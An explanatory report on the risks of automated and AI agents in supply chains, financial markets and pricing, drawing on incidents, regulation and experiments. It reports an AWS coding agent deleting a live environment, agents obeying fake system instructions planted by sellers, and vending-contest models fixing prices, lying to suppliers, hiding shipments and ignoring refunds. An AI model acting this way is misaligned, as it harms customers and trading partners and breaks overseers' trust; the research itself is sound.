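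The most useful preparation may be modest. A company could keep a recent offline copy of its open orders, supplier contacts and unpaid invoices, and have staff practise working from it a few times a year. This could keep medicine deliveries going or a small supplier solvent until the systems came back, though it would not keep a whole supply chain running.

### Outages linked to AI

The closest documented case of an AI agent causing a stoppage was much smaller and did not involve a supply chain. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

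Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, saying the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be true, since excessive permissions would have allowed the agent to carry out a bad decision. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, and Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems. The interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. In a network of firms, a deleted ordering system would affect trading partners who had no say in its access controls.

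In November 2026, several larger outages raised suspicions about AI. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. Excess data on its telecommunications network had destabilised old air traffic control equipment, disrupting radar and aircraft communications at 17 of 22 control centres, according to *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft had suffered an outage of nearly 24 hours the day before, and JPMorgan Chase's systems failed three days later.

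The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he believed AI was responsible for the outages, citing a technology industry contact he would not name. Microsoft and Chase instead blamed software bugs, and the FAA traced the extra data to routers in Texas and Arkansas but had not announced an underlying cause, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The only recent outage that officials had explicitly tied to AI affected an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, while staff were fixing a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance.

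AI may have contributed to other outages in the same indirect way. It finds old software flaws so quickly that companies have to install many more fixes. Experts in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) warn that rushed fixes to core systems can fail. Microsoft repaired more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Leaving flaws open is also dangerous, as JLR discovered, so companies need a way to test fixes quickly and return to the previous version if something breaks.

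Aviation also has an advantage over freight, which has no equivalent of the FAA. In the flight stop, the FAA could see that its control centres were in trouble and had the authority to ground aircraft across the country.

### Does automation make recovery faster?

Automation can also shorten disruptions. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (2026), Gieger and Metzger argue that AI agents can detect a problem, compare options and respond in minutes, where companies once needed days. An agent that learned of a supplier's failure could check stocks, change the production schedule and start buying from another supplier. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software for this purpose, and the article reports no trial comparing companies with and without such agents.

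The size of the possible saving is uncertain. Gieger and Metzger cite an estimate that supply chain disruptions cost $86 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *How AI Erased a $184 Billion Supply Chain Blind Spot* (2026) puts the annual cost at $184 billion and attributes much of it to the delay between spotting a problem and fixing it. C.H. Robinson's experience with missed pickups suggests that this explanation is plausible for everyday disruptions.

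Maersk contained its malware in a day but lost business for weeks. Jaguar Land Rover switched off its systems within hours but needed more than five weeks to start making cars again. Most of that time probably went into making the systems safe and rebuilding them. Slow detection was not the main problem at either company, or at Toyota, once their systems had failed. AI could also speed up recovery, especially now that it can write and test large amounts of software, but engineers would still have to be sure that the attackers had gone.

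Better detection could have helped JLR much more before 31 August. The hackers had been inside the network since at least June, and monitoring software that found them then might have prevented the shutdown.

AI agents could also help the customers of a failed company. Suppose Maersk's systems failed again and a thousand shippers used agents to look for space with other lines. The first few hundred might find it within minutes. Because the agents could not add room on the ships, the rest would compete for the few places left, and their agents might keep raising their offers or book more space than the shippers needed. Gieger and Metzger acknowledge that companies with similar data and methods could all turn to the same suppliers and transport at once.

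Agents at a company whose systems had failed could help only if they were still running. A JLR agent that relied on the company's own network would have gone offline with everything else on 31 August, just as Toyota's backup failed along with the system it was meant to replace. A company that expects agents to manage its recovery would have to run them on separate systems and give them their own copies of its orders and contacts.

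## The 2010 flash crash and the limits placed on automated trading since

On 6 May 2010, American markets crashed and largely recovered within half an hour. Most trading software ran as its owners had designed it throughout, whereas the trouble at Maersk, Toyota and Jaguar Land Rover began when software stopped. Share trading has the longest record of automated firms dealing with one another under public oversight, and regulators have since added limits and observed how well they work.

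### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The fullest account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which oversees US futures, and the SEC, which oversees US shares.

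On 6 May, the fund company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale of similar size partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours to sell.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
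|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed trading firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought; the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then rises |
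| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The high-speed firms make money by buying and reselling within moments, and they avoid holding much at any time. When few outside investors wanted to buy, the firms passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the firms' reselling pushes volume up to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no more investors want to buy. The factory in the Beer Game similarly has difficulty telling its customers' reactions from real demand.

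Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. Offers to buy E-Minis fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million by 2:45 p.m. An SEC official later said that offers close to the current price had looked stable for most of the afternoon. The decline was visible only in the full list of waiting orders, so a trader watching the best prices had little warning.

Duffy (2010), speaking for the futures exchange CME, told the US Senate that the five-second pause was set off when several traders sold 1,100 contracts, worth roughly $60 million, and the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The pause was too short for a person to work out what had gone wrong, but it gave trading firms' software time to place new offers. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during it.

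The pause worked partly because E-Minis trade on a single exchange, while shares trade on many. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, including Accenture and Procter & Gamble, but orders then went to other exchanges, which may have had even fewer buyers. Both companies' shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover, according to CME Group.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had switched off their systems or were offering much lower prices, so some orders met "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only where the price was at least 60% away from its earlier level, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. An investor who had sold at 59%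 below the earlier price did not get the shares back. The exchanges chose the cut-off after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon knew which sales would stand. In September, the SEC approved clearer cancellation rules, which appear in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), and two months later it banned stub quotes.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report gives the fund company's program a central role. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), the futures exchange CME Group defended the sale as a legitimate hedge carried out in small orders. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. By the regulators' own count, the program had sold about 35,000 of them by 2:45, so it sold more than half after prices had stopped falling.

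That weakens the idea that one seller simply overwhelmed the market. It does not rule out the program as a cause, because 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes is still a lot to sell when buyers are leaving, and the program had no rule to slow its selling as the price fell. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but the order data from 6 May give little reason to think that he caused the crash. The data fit the regulators' explanation that a large sale reached a market with few buyers, and simulations can reproduce a crash from those two conditions alone.

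If that explanation is right, removing bad actors would not have prevented the crash. The fund company could lawfully sell and the trading firms could lawfully stop buying, just as contracted carriers may refuse loads in a tight freight market. The new rules therefore limited how far and how fast any firm's orders could move prices.

### How the new controls work

Price bands stop a share from trading too far from its recent average price. The exchanges run them jointly under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan. The plan's software sets limits above and below a share's average price over the past five minutes. The limits are 5% from that average for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less.

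If a large company's share has averaged $25, for example, nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers accept all the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which every other exchange must observe, so orders can't go elsewhere as they did in 2010.

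The bands move with the price, so they catch sudden falls better than steady ones. Suppose the same share loses 30 cents a minute. After ten minutes it trades at $22, down 12%. But its average price over the last five minutes is $22.75, which puts the lower limit at about $21.61, so trading continues. The bands are designed this way so that a share can fall if the company is worth less.

Market-wide halts stop all US share trading when the market as a whole falls sharply. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the SEC approved revised rules for these halts at the same time as the bands. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply near the end of the day.

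A third control acts before an order reaches the market. Since 2011, a broker with direct access to an exchange has had to use automatic checks that block orders that look like mistakes or would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit. The checks resemble the spending caps that steadied ordering agents in the Beer Game, but the law requires them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply.

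The fourth is a common record of orders. The CFTC gathered its E-Mini data within a few weeks because one exchange held it all, but share-trading records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers report each order, change, cancellation and trade to it, but reports can arrive the next morning, so the record can help investigators explain a crash but not stop one. It also concentrates sensitive data. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

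### Knight Capital, 2012

Pre-trade checks were already required when a 45-minute mistake cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million. The firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the on-off signal that had once activated the old program, so when the new service opened on 1 August 2012, the signal restarted the old program on that server.

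The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones. It had once stopped when the customer had all the shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the program. Now it kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

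Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that named the old program, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

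Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too. This is the kind of emergency Bainbridge described. A simple automatic check that compared the shares customers had ordered with the shares the servers were buying could have shut the servers down within seconds.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's erroneous trades in only six stocks, because the prices of the others had not moved far enough to qualify for cancellation. The case shows that legally requiring controls does little if nobody tests whether they can stop an order. Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certification in 2012, but the SEC found it defective because it did not state that the firm's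 controls complied with the rule.

### Halts in 2015, 2020 and since

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening. They triggered nearly 1,300 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one. Dealers price a fund by looking at what it holds. When some of those holdings had not opened or were paused, dealers could not tell what the fund was worth and offered much less for it, so its price hit its limit too. Pauses in individual shares could therefore make trading in the funds that held them less orderly.

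Exchanges changed how they reopen shares after a pause. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Federal Register, 2019) ended the practice of making the bands twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading.

The evidence that the bands prevent bad trades is mixed. In one study, SEC staff found no sign that clearly erroneous trades had become less common. They also found many pauses in less frequently traded shares, a large proportion of them early in the day. Some of these pauses may have interrupted trading in shares that were simply hard to price.

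In 2023, the exchanges proposed putting almost all exchange-traded products under the narrower 5% bands. They calculated that narrower bands would have prevented trades worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million during the period they studied. In most of these cases, the price moved back within ten minutes, which suggests the trades took place at poor prices. Individual products also had fewer pauses after they moved to the narrower bands.

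The SEC still rejected the proposal (Federal Register, 2024). It covered more than 2,000 products, but a few heavily traded ones, which used borrowing or similar methods to magnify price changes, dominated the figures. The results therefore gave little information about the nearly 2,000 others, and narrower bands might have halted trading in some of them whenever their true value changed. Even regulators with a complete record of trades find it difficult to choose where a circuit breaker should trip.

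In March 2020, the market-wide halt stopped trading on four days. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so the halts did not end the selling. The spread of Covid-19 had given investors good reason to think companies were worth less. But the market reopened in an orderly way each time and never reached the 13% threshold. Nobody can say with confidence how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

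The bands also apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., and exchanges have been preparing for trading around the clock. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* points out that trading conditions vary with the time of day. At 3 a.m., a five-minute average might be based on a handful of trades or none.

### AI agents as traders

Most of this experience comes from conventional trading programs. An SEC staff report (2020) found that such programs have improved share trading in normal conditions, though some kinds may worsen periods of stress. AI agents now trade too. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or procedures for reporting failures in their AI models.

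Wang and Saxena first tested how three language models would manage a holding of 300 shares. They showed each model recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline claiming that the company was under investigation. When the headline was included, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and an OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

The researchers then put hundreds of agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for one share, together with traders who bought whenever it became cheap. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, it did so in every run. Without needing to communicate, the agents read the same news, reached the same decision and placed their orders within the same four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy.

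The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the second column, something other than the agents starts a crash like the one in 2010, and the agents may then deepen it.

| Control | Fake headline | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price bands | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
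| Limit on each agent's losses | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The exchange's bands never triggered a pause in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Because the selling took several minutes, the five-minute average fell along with the price, as it did for the share losing 30 cents a minute. The freeze worked much better because it compared each minute's fall with the market's usual movement. It stopped the agents' orders for ten minutes without waiting for the language model, which might have taken minutes to answer. It also caused between 0.2 and 2.4 unnecessary halts an hour in calm conditions, depending on the model and the setting.

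How a loss limit works matters as much as where a company sets it. In the experiment, an agent stopped trading once it had lost 3% of its holding's value. When the researchers instead gave agents a conventional stop-loss, which sells the shares at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

The simulated market was thinly traded, and its agents all worked on a four-minute cycle. When their cycles varied between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. In deeper markets, it took proportionally more agents to cause a crash. Using three different models instead of one did little to prevent these crashes, since all three tended to sell in response to the headline.

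Testing agents on past incidents may make them look safer than they are. The researchers replayed a hoax from 2013, when hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and recognised the hoax in most of the others. When the message said "the President" instead, it sold in 96% of cases.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none included a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects agents to work mainly under human supervision and within fixed limits in the near term. He argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how firms connect and govern them. The headline experiment supports his argument, because the agents crashed the market together even though each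 followed a defensible policy of selling on bad news.

### What freight could copy

The checks a broker runs before an order goes out are the easiest to transfer to automated firms, because each firm can apply them to its own agents without a central exchange. A shipper's booking system could compare the trucks an agent has reserved with the loads waiting, and block the agent if there are more trucks than loads. Knight lacked this kind of comparison. The block has to be in the booking system, where an agent cannot argue its way past it, and someone should test it by trying to break the limit. Several proposals for governing AI agents already borrow such checks, along with circuit breakers.

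A price band is harder to copy in trucking, where there are fewer recent prices to base it on. A large company's shares may change hands thousands of times in five minutes, while a route between two small towns may carry only a few loads a week. A band around last month's average would block sensible bookings before a holiday or after a storm. Bands might work on busy routes within a single load-matching platform, which could calculate a recent price from its own bookings. But if only that platform paused, shippers could turn to brokers or call carriers directly, much as orders for Accenture moved to other exchanges. To prevent this, competing platforms would have to agree on when to pause, which might raise concerns under competition law.

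An exchange can cancel share trades by reversing the entries in its records, but cancelling a freight booking does not recover the time a driver has spent travelling to a warehouse, or the fuel and warehouse space already used. Freight mistakes are still easy to undo between the booking and the truck's departure, so a company could hold unusually large or expensive bookings until a person has looked at them. An hour's delay may not matter for a load due to leave the next day.

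Pausing share trading does little harm because shares don't spoil while the market is closed. Stopping refrigerated trucks for a few hours could ruin fish or vaccines, and any stopped truck can block a dock or leave a shop without stock. A circuit breaker for freight would therefore have to stop new bookings while letting goods already on the move arrive. Even then, a hospital might need a truck during the pause. Someone would have to decide in advance which loads are exempt and who can approve others, and the staff on duty would need enough practice to arrange these deliveries by hand.

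Automatic rebooking in freight carries a danger similar to that of automatic selling. An agent might have a rule that moves a load to another carrier whenever a delivery is more than two hours late. If a snowstorm delayed thousands of trucks, such agents would all compete for the same few replacements, as shippers' agents might compete for ship space if Maersk's systems failed again. A safer rule would have the agent stop booking and pass the late loads to a dispatcher, although that requires enough dispatchers to handle a storm.

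A common record would help investigators work out afterwards what had happened. Much of the data already exists in the electronic messages that companies exchange, but carriers would probably be as reluctant to hand it over as they are to share it with a joint planner. The SEC could order exchanges and brokers to share their records because they need its permission to operate. Freight companies answer to different authorities for safety, competition and customs, often in more than one country, and none of these authorities has similar power over the whole network.

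## AI agents that set prices and bargain with each other

The 2010 crash hurt many of the firms in the market, so they had good reason to accept the limits that followed. But when pricing software keeps prices high, the sellers gain, so they have no reason to complain. Their customers pay more and often cannot tell whether the price is fair.

### How a high price can last without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, explain it with a model of two sellers, each of which loses business when it raises its price and gains business when its rival does.

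Suppose carriers A and B are the only ones serving a route, and each load costs them $1,000 to carry. Each can charge $1,200 or $1,300. With prices in hundreds of dollars, let a carrier's weekly business be

loads = 16 − 2 × own price + rival's price

| A's price | B's price | A's loads | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 4 | $800 | $800 |
| $1,300 | $1,300 | 3 | $900 | $900 |
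| $1,200 | $1,300 | 5 | $1,000 | $600 |

If sellers A and B both charge $1,200, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. If both charge $1,300, A can gain $100 in the first week by undercutting B. But if B responds by charging $1,200 from then on, A earns $800 a week instead of the $900 it earned when both charged $1,300. By the third week, A has lost more than it gained.

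Let δ be the value A places on a dollar of next week's profit compared with a dollar today. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

900 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 800δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A carrier that cares at least half as much about next week as about this week will therefore leave the price alone.

Collusion also depends on how quickly firms notice a price cut. If B takes four weeks to notice the lower price, A earns the extra profit for four weeks, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.84. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes leaves almost no time to profit from undercutting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) gives this as one of the main reasons to expect algorithms to make collusion easier.

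Customers on this route pay $100 more per load and ship six loads a week instead of eight. The carriers have never communicated, and each chose its own price.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its developers said most buyers let it run without human intervention.

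Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in a paper also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

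Stations that expected higher profits anyway might have been more likely to buy the software. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, since a head office might subsidise the software regardless of conditions at any one station.

Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%, and only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some stations adopted it, but rose by almost 40% if all of them did. That increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11 cents.

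Local monopolists are a useful comparison because they have no one to collude with. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, they should have gained too. The stations' behaviour also fits the two-carrier example. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase.

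The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad found an average increase of 9%, and of 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the vendor might have been coordinating them, whereas separate programs would have had to learn to avoid price wars on their own. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any petrol brand or software company.

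### From learning programs to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated separate pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running score of how profitable each price has been in each situation. Pairs of these programs learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts for a limited time.

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), such programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then found that language models could also keep prices high, without special training. The wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

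Those experiments mostly used identical or nearly identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents. They used the DeepSeek-R1 model and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to consider profits.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less price data | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one | 21% |
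| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A regulator therefore cannot assume that prices will be competitive just because firms have bought different models. Keppo and colleagues say that pairing a language model with Q-learning disrupted collusion entirely, because the two never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. But when the Q-learning program kept learning, customers still paid 8% more than the competitive price, a slightly larger markup than in the experiment with unequal data.

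Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. They found that prices depended heavily on how a company set up its agent. Two agents that each chose a price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary of how their own prices had performed, and every 25 rounds they listed possible prices with a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

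The second arrangement is also cheaper to run because it calls the language model less often. A company might choose between the two based on computing costs, without considering how the choice would affect its customers.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, one sometimes set a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly. The first occasionally lowered its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers' prices stayed well above cost. A regulator looking for identical or steady prices could miss this pattern.

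### The case that such collusion is rare

In the same experiments, conventional pricing programs usually ended up competing. Of 21 pairings that did not include a learning rule called UCB, 20 reached competitive prices within 10 million rounds. When two UCB programs faced each other, prices stayed near the maximum.

However, competition can take a long time to develop. Programs that could work out what every possible price would have earned took up to 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months at one price change an hour. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds, and 10 million rounds at that rate would take more than 1,100 years.

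Hidden prices also protect customers. In two experiments, Wang and colleagues had language models compete as suppliers for ten rounds without seeing one another's decisions. Prices and quantities moved towards the competitive level. Ten rounds may be too few for collusion to develop, but hidden prices also make collusion harder to sustain, because a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not know about. Shippers and carriers negotiate most freight contracts privately, so one carrier could offer a discount that another would never see.

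The petrol station study supports part of this argument, since margins in small markets rose only when every station had the software. But small markets are common, and America's thousands of carriers do not help a shipper if only two serve its route. Trucks, unlike petrol stations, can at least move to a route where prices are high. Container shipping is more exposed, because it has few large companies and a new competitor would need ships and access to ports.

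Collusion between AI agents seems most likely where a few sellers can see one another's prices, all use automated pricing and face little threat from new competitors. Many markets do not meet these conditions. Where markets do meet them, the evidence is strong enough that authorities should check prices without waiting for complaints.

### Agents that shop for customers

Customers can have agents too, and these could in principle make markets more competitive by comparing more offers than a person would. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to test this. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay.

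Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal cost $10 on average, a customer who got everything for $9 gained $11, while one who paid $9 for a meal without outdoor seating lost $9.

When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Customers did worse with a keyword search, although the leading models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, regardless of its other features.

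When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

They also tended to accept the first offer. When three equally good businesses made proposals, the first won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third often won almost nothing. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a market like that, a seller gains more from answering faster than from lowering its price. C.H. Robinson's 32-second quotes would be very valuable if shippers' agents behaved this way.

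Some businesses also tried to deceive the agents with fake awards, invented customer reviews, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. The fake system instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. But Sonnet 4.5 still shopped carelessly in some tests, taking the first offer every time.

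These were 2025 models, and later ones may compare offers better. A company does not have to rely on that, because it could block its agent from accepting any offer until a fixed time has passed or three quotes have arrived. Shippers already do something similar when they hold an auction for a year's freight.

### Cartels and lies in a vending machine contest

Agents that can talk to one another can agree on a price, so they may not need tacit collusion. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an early version of the contest.

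In a later round, the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Undercutting the others can raise profit. For example, if three machines split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each earns $65, but a machine that charges $2.14 and gets all 300 sales earns $192.

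Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later made similar proposals. The broken truces show that cartels between agents can be unstable, though customers may still pay more while a truce lasts.

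By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games in which the newest models did not collude. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with an average of $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

All three models still deceived suppliers. In a separate game without competitors, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false quote. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok's notes to itself included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

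Testing an agent only for price-fixing would have missed this. So would the fixed limits that freight brokers place on their agents, because buying soda for $1.00 is well within any sensible limit. The supplier could have protected itself by asking for an invoice, and a company could require its agent to attach one whenever it quotes a competitor's price.

Some customers also lost out. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. Real businesses that ignore them face complaints, payment disputes and bad reviews, so the contest probably makes this look more profitable than it is.

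### Competing for a shared resource

Agents can also serve people badly without any seller gaining. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied groups of users who needed the same limited resource. In some runs, one agent acted for everybody. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all | Separate agents |
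|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of accepted changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

When an urgent patient needs a slot at a full clinic, somebody has to move a routine booking and tell the people affected, as a warehouse with full loading docks must when an urgent truck arrives. Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

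For four of the five models, agents in the clinic did at least as well when they could not message one another. They could still read the shared calendar and patient notes. Opus 5's success rate was 81% without messages and 69.5% with them in the matching runs. Firms that share a warehouse may therefore benefit more from an accurate common calendar than from letting their agents negotiate every slot.

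In the computing experiment, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to 16. GPT and Qwen agents were more forceful, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually produced better results for the group, but that would not help a user whose job was stopped.

In the fourth experiment, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. A single agent for the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

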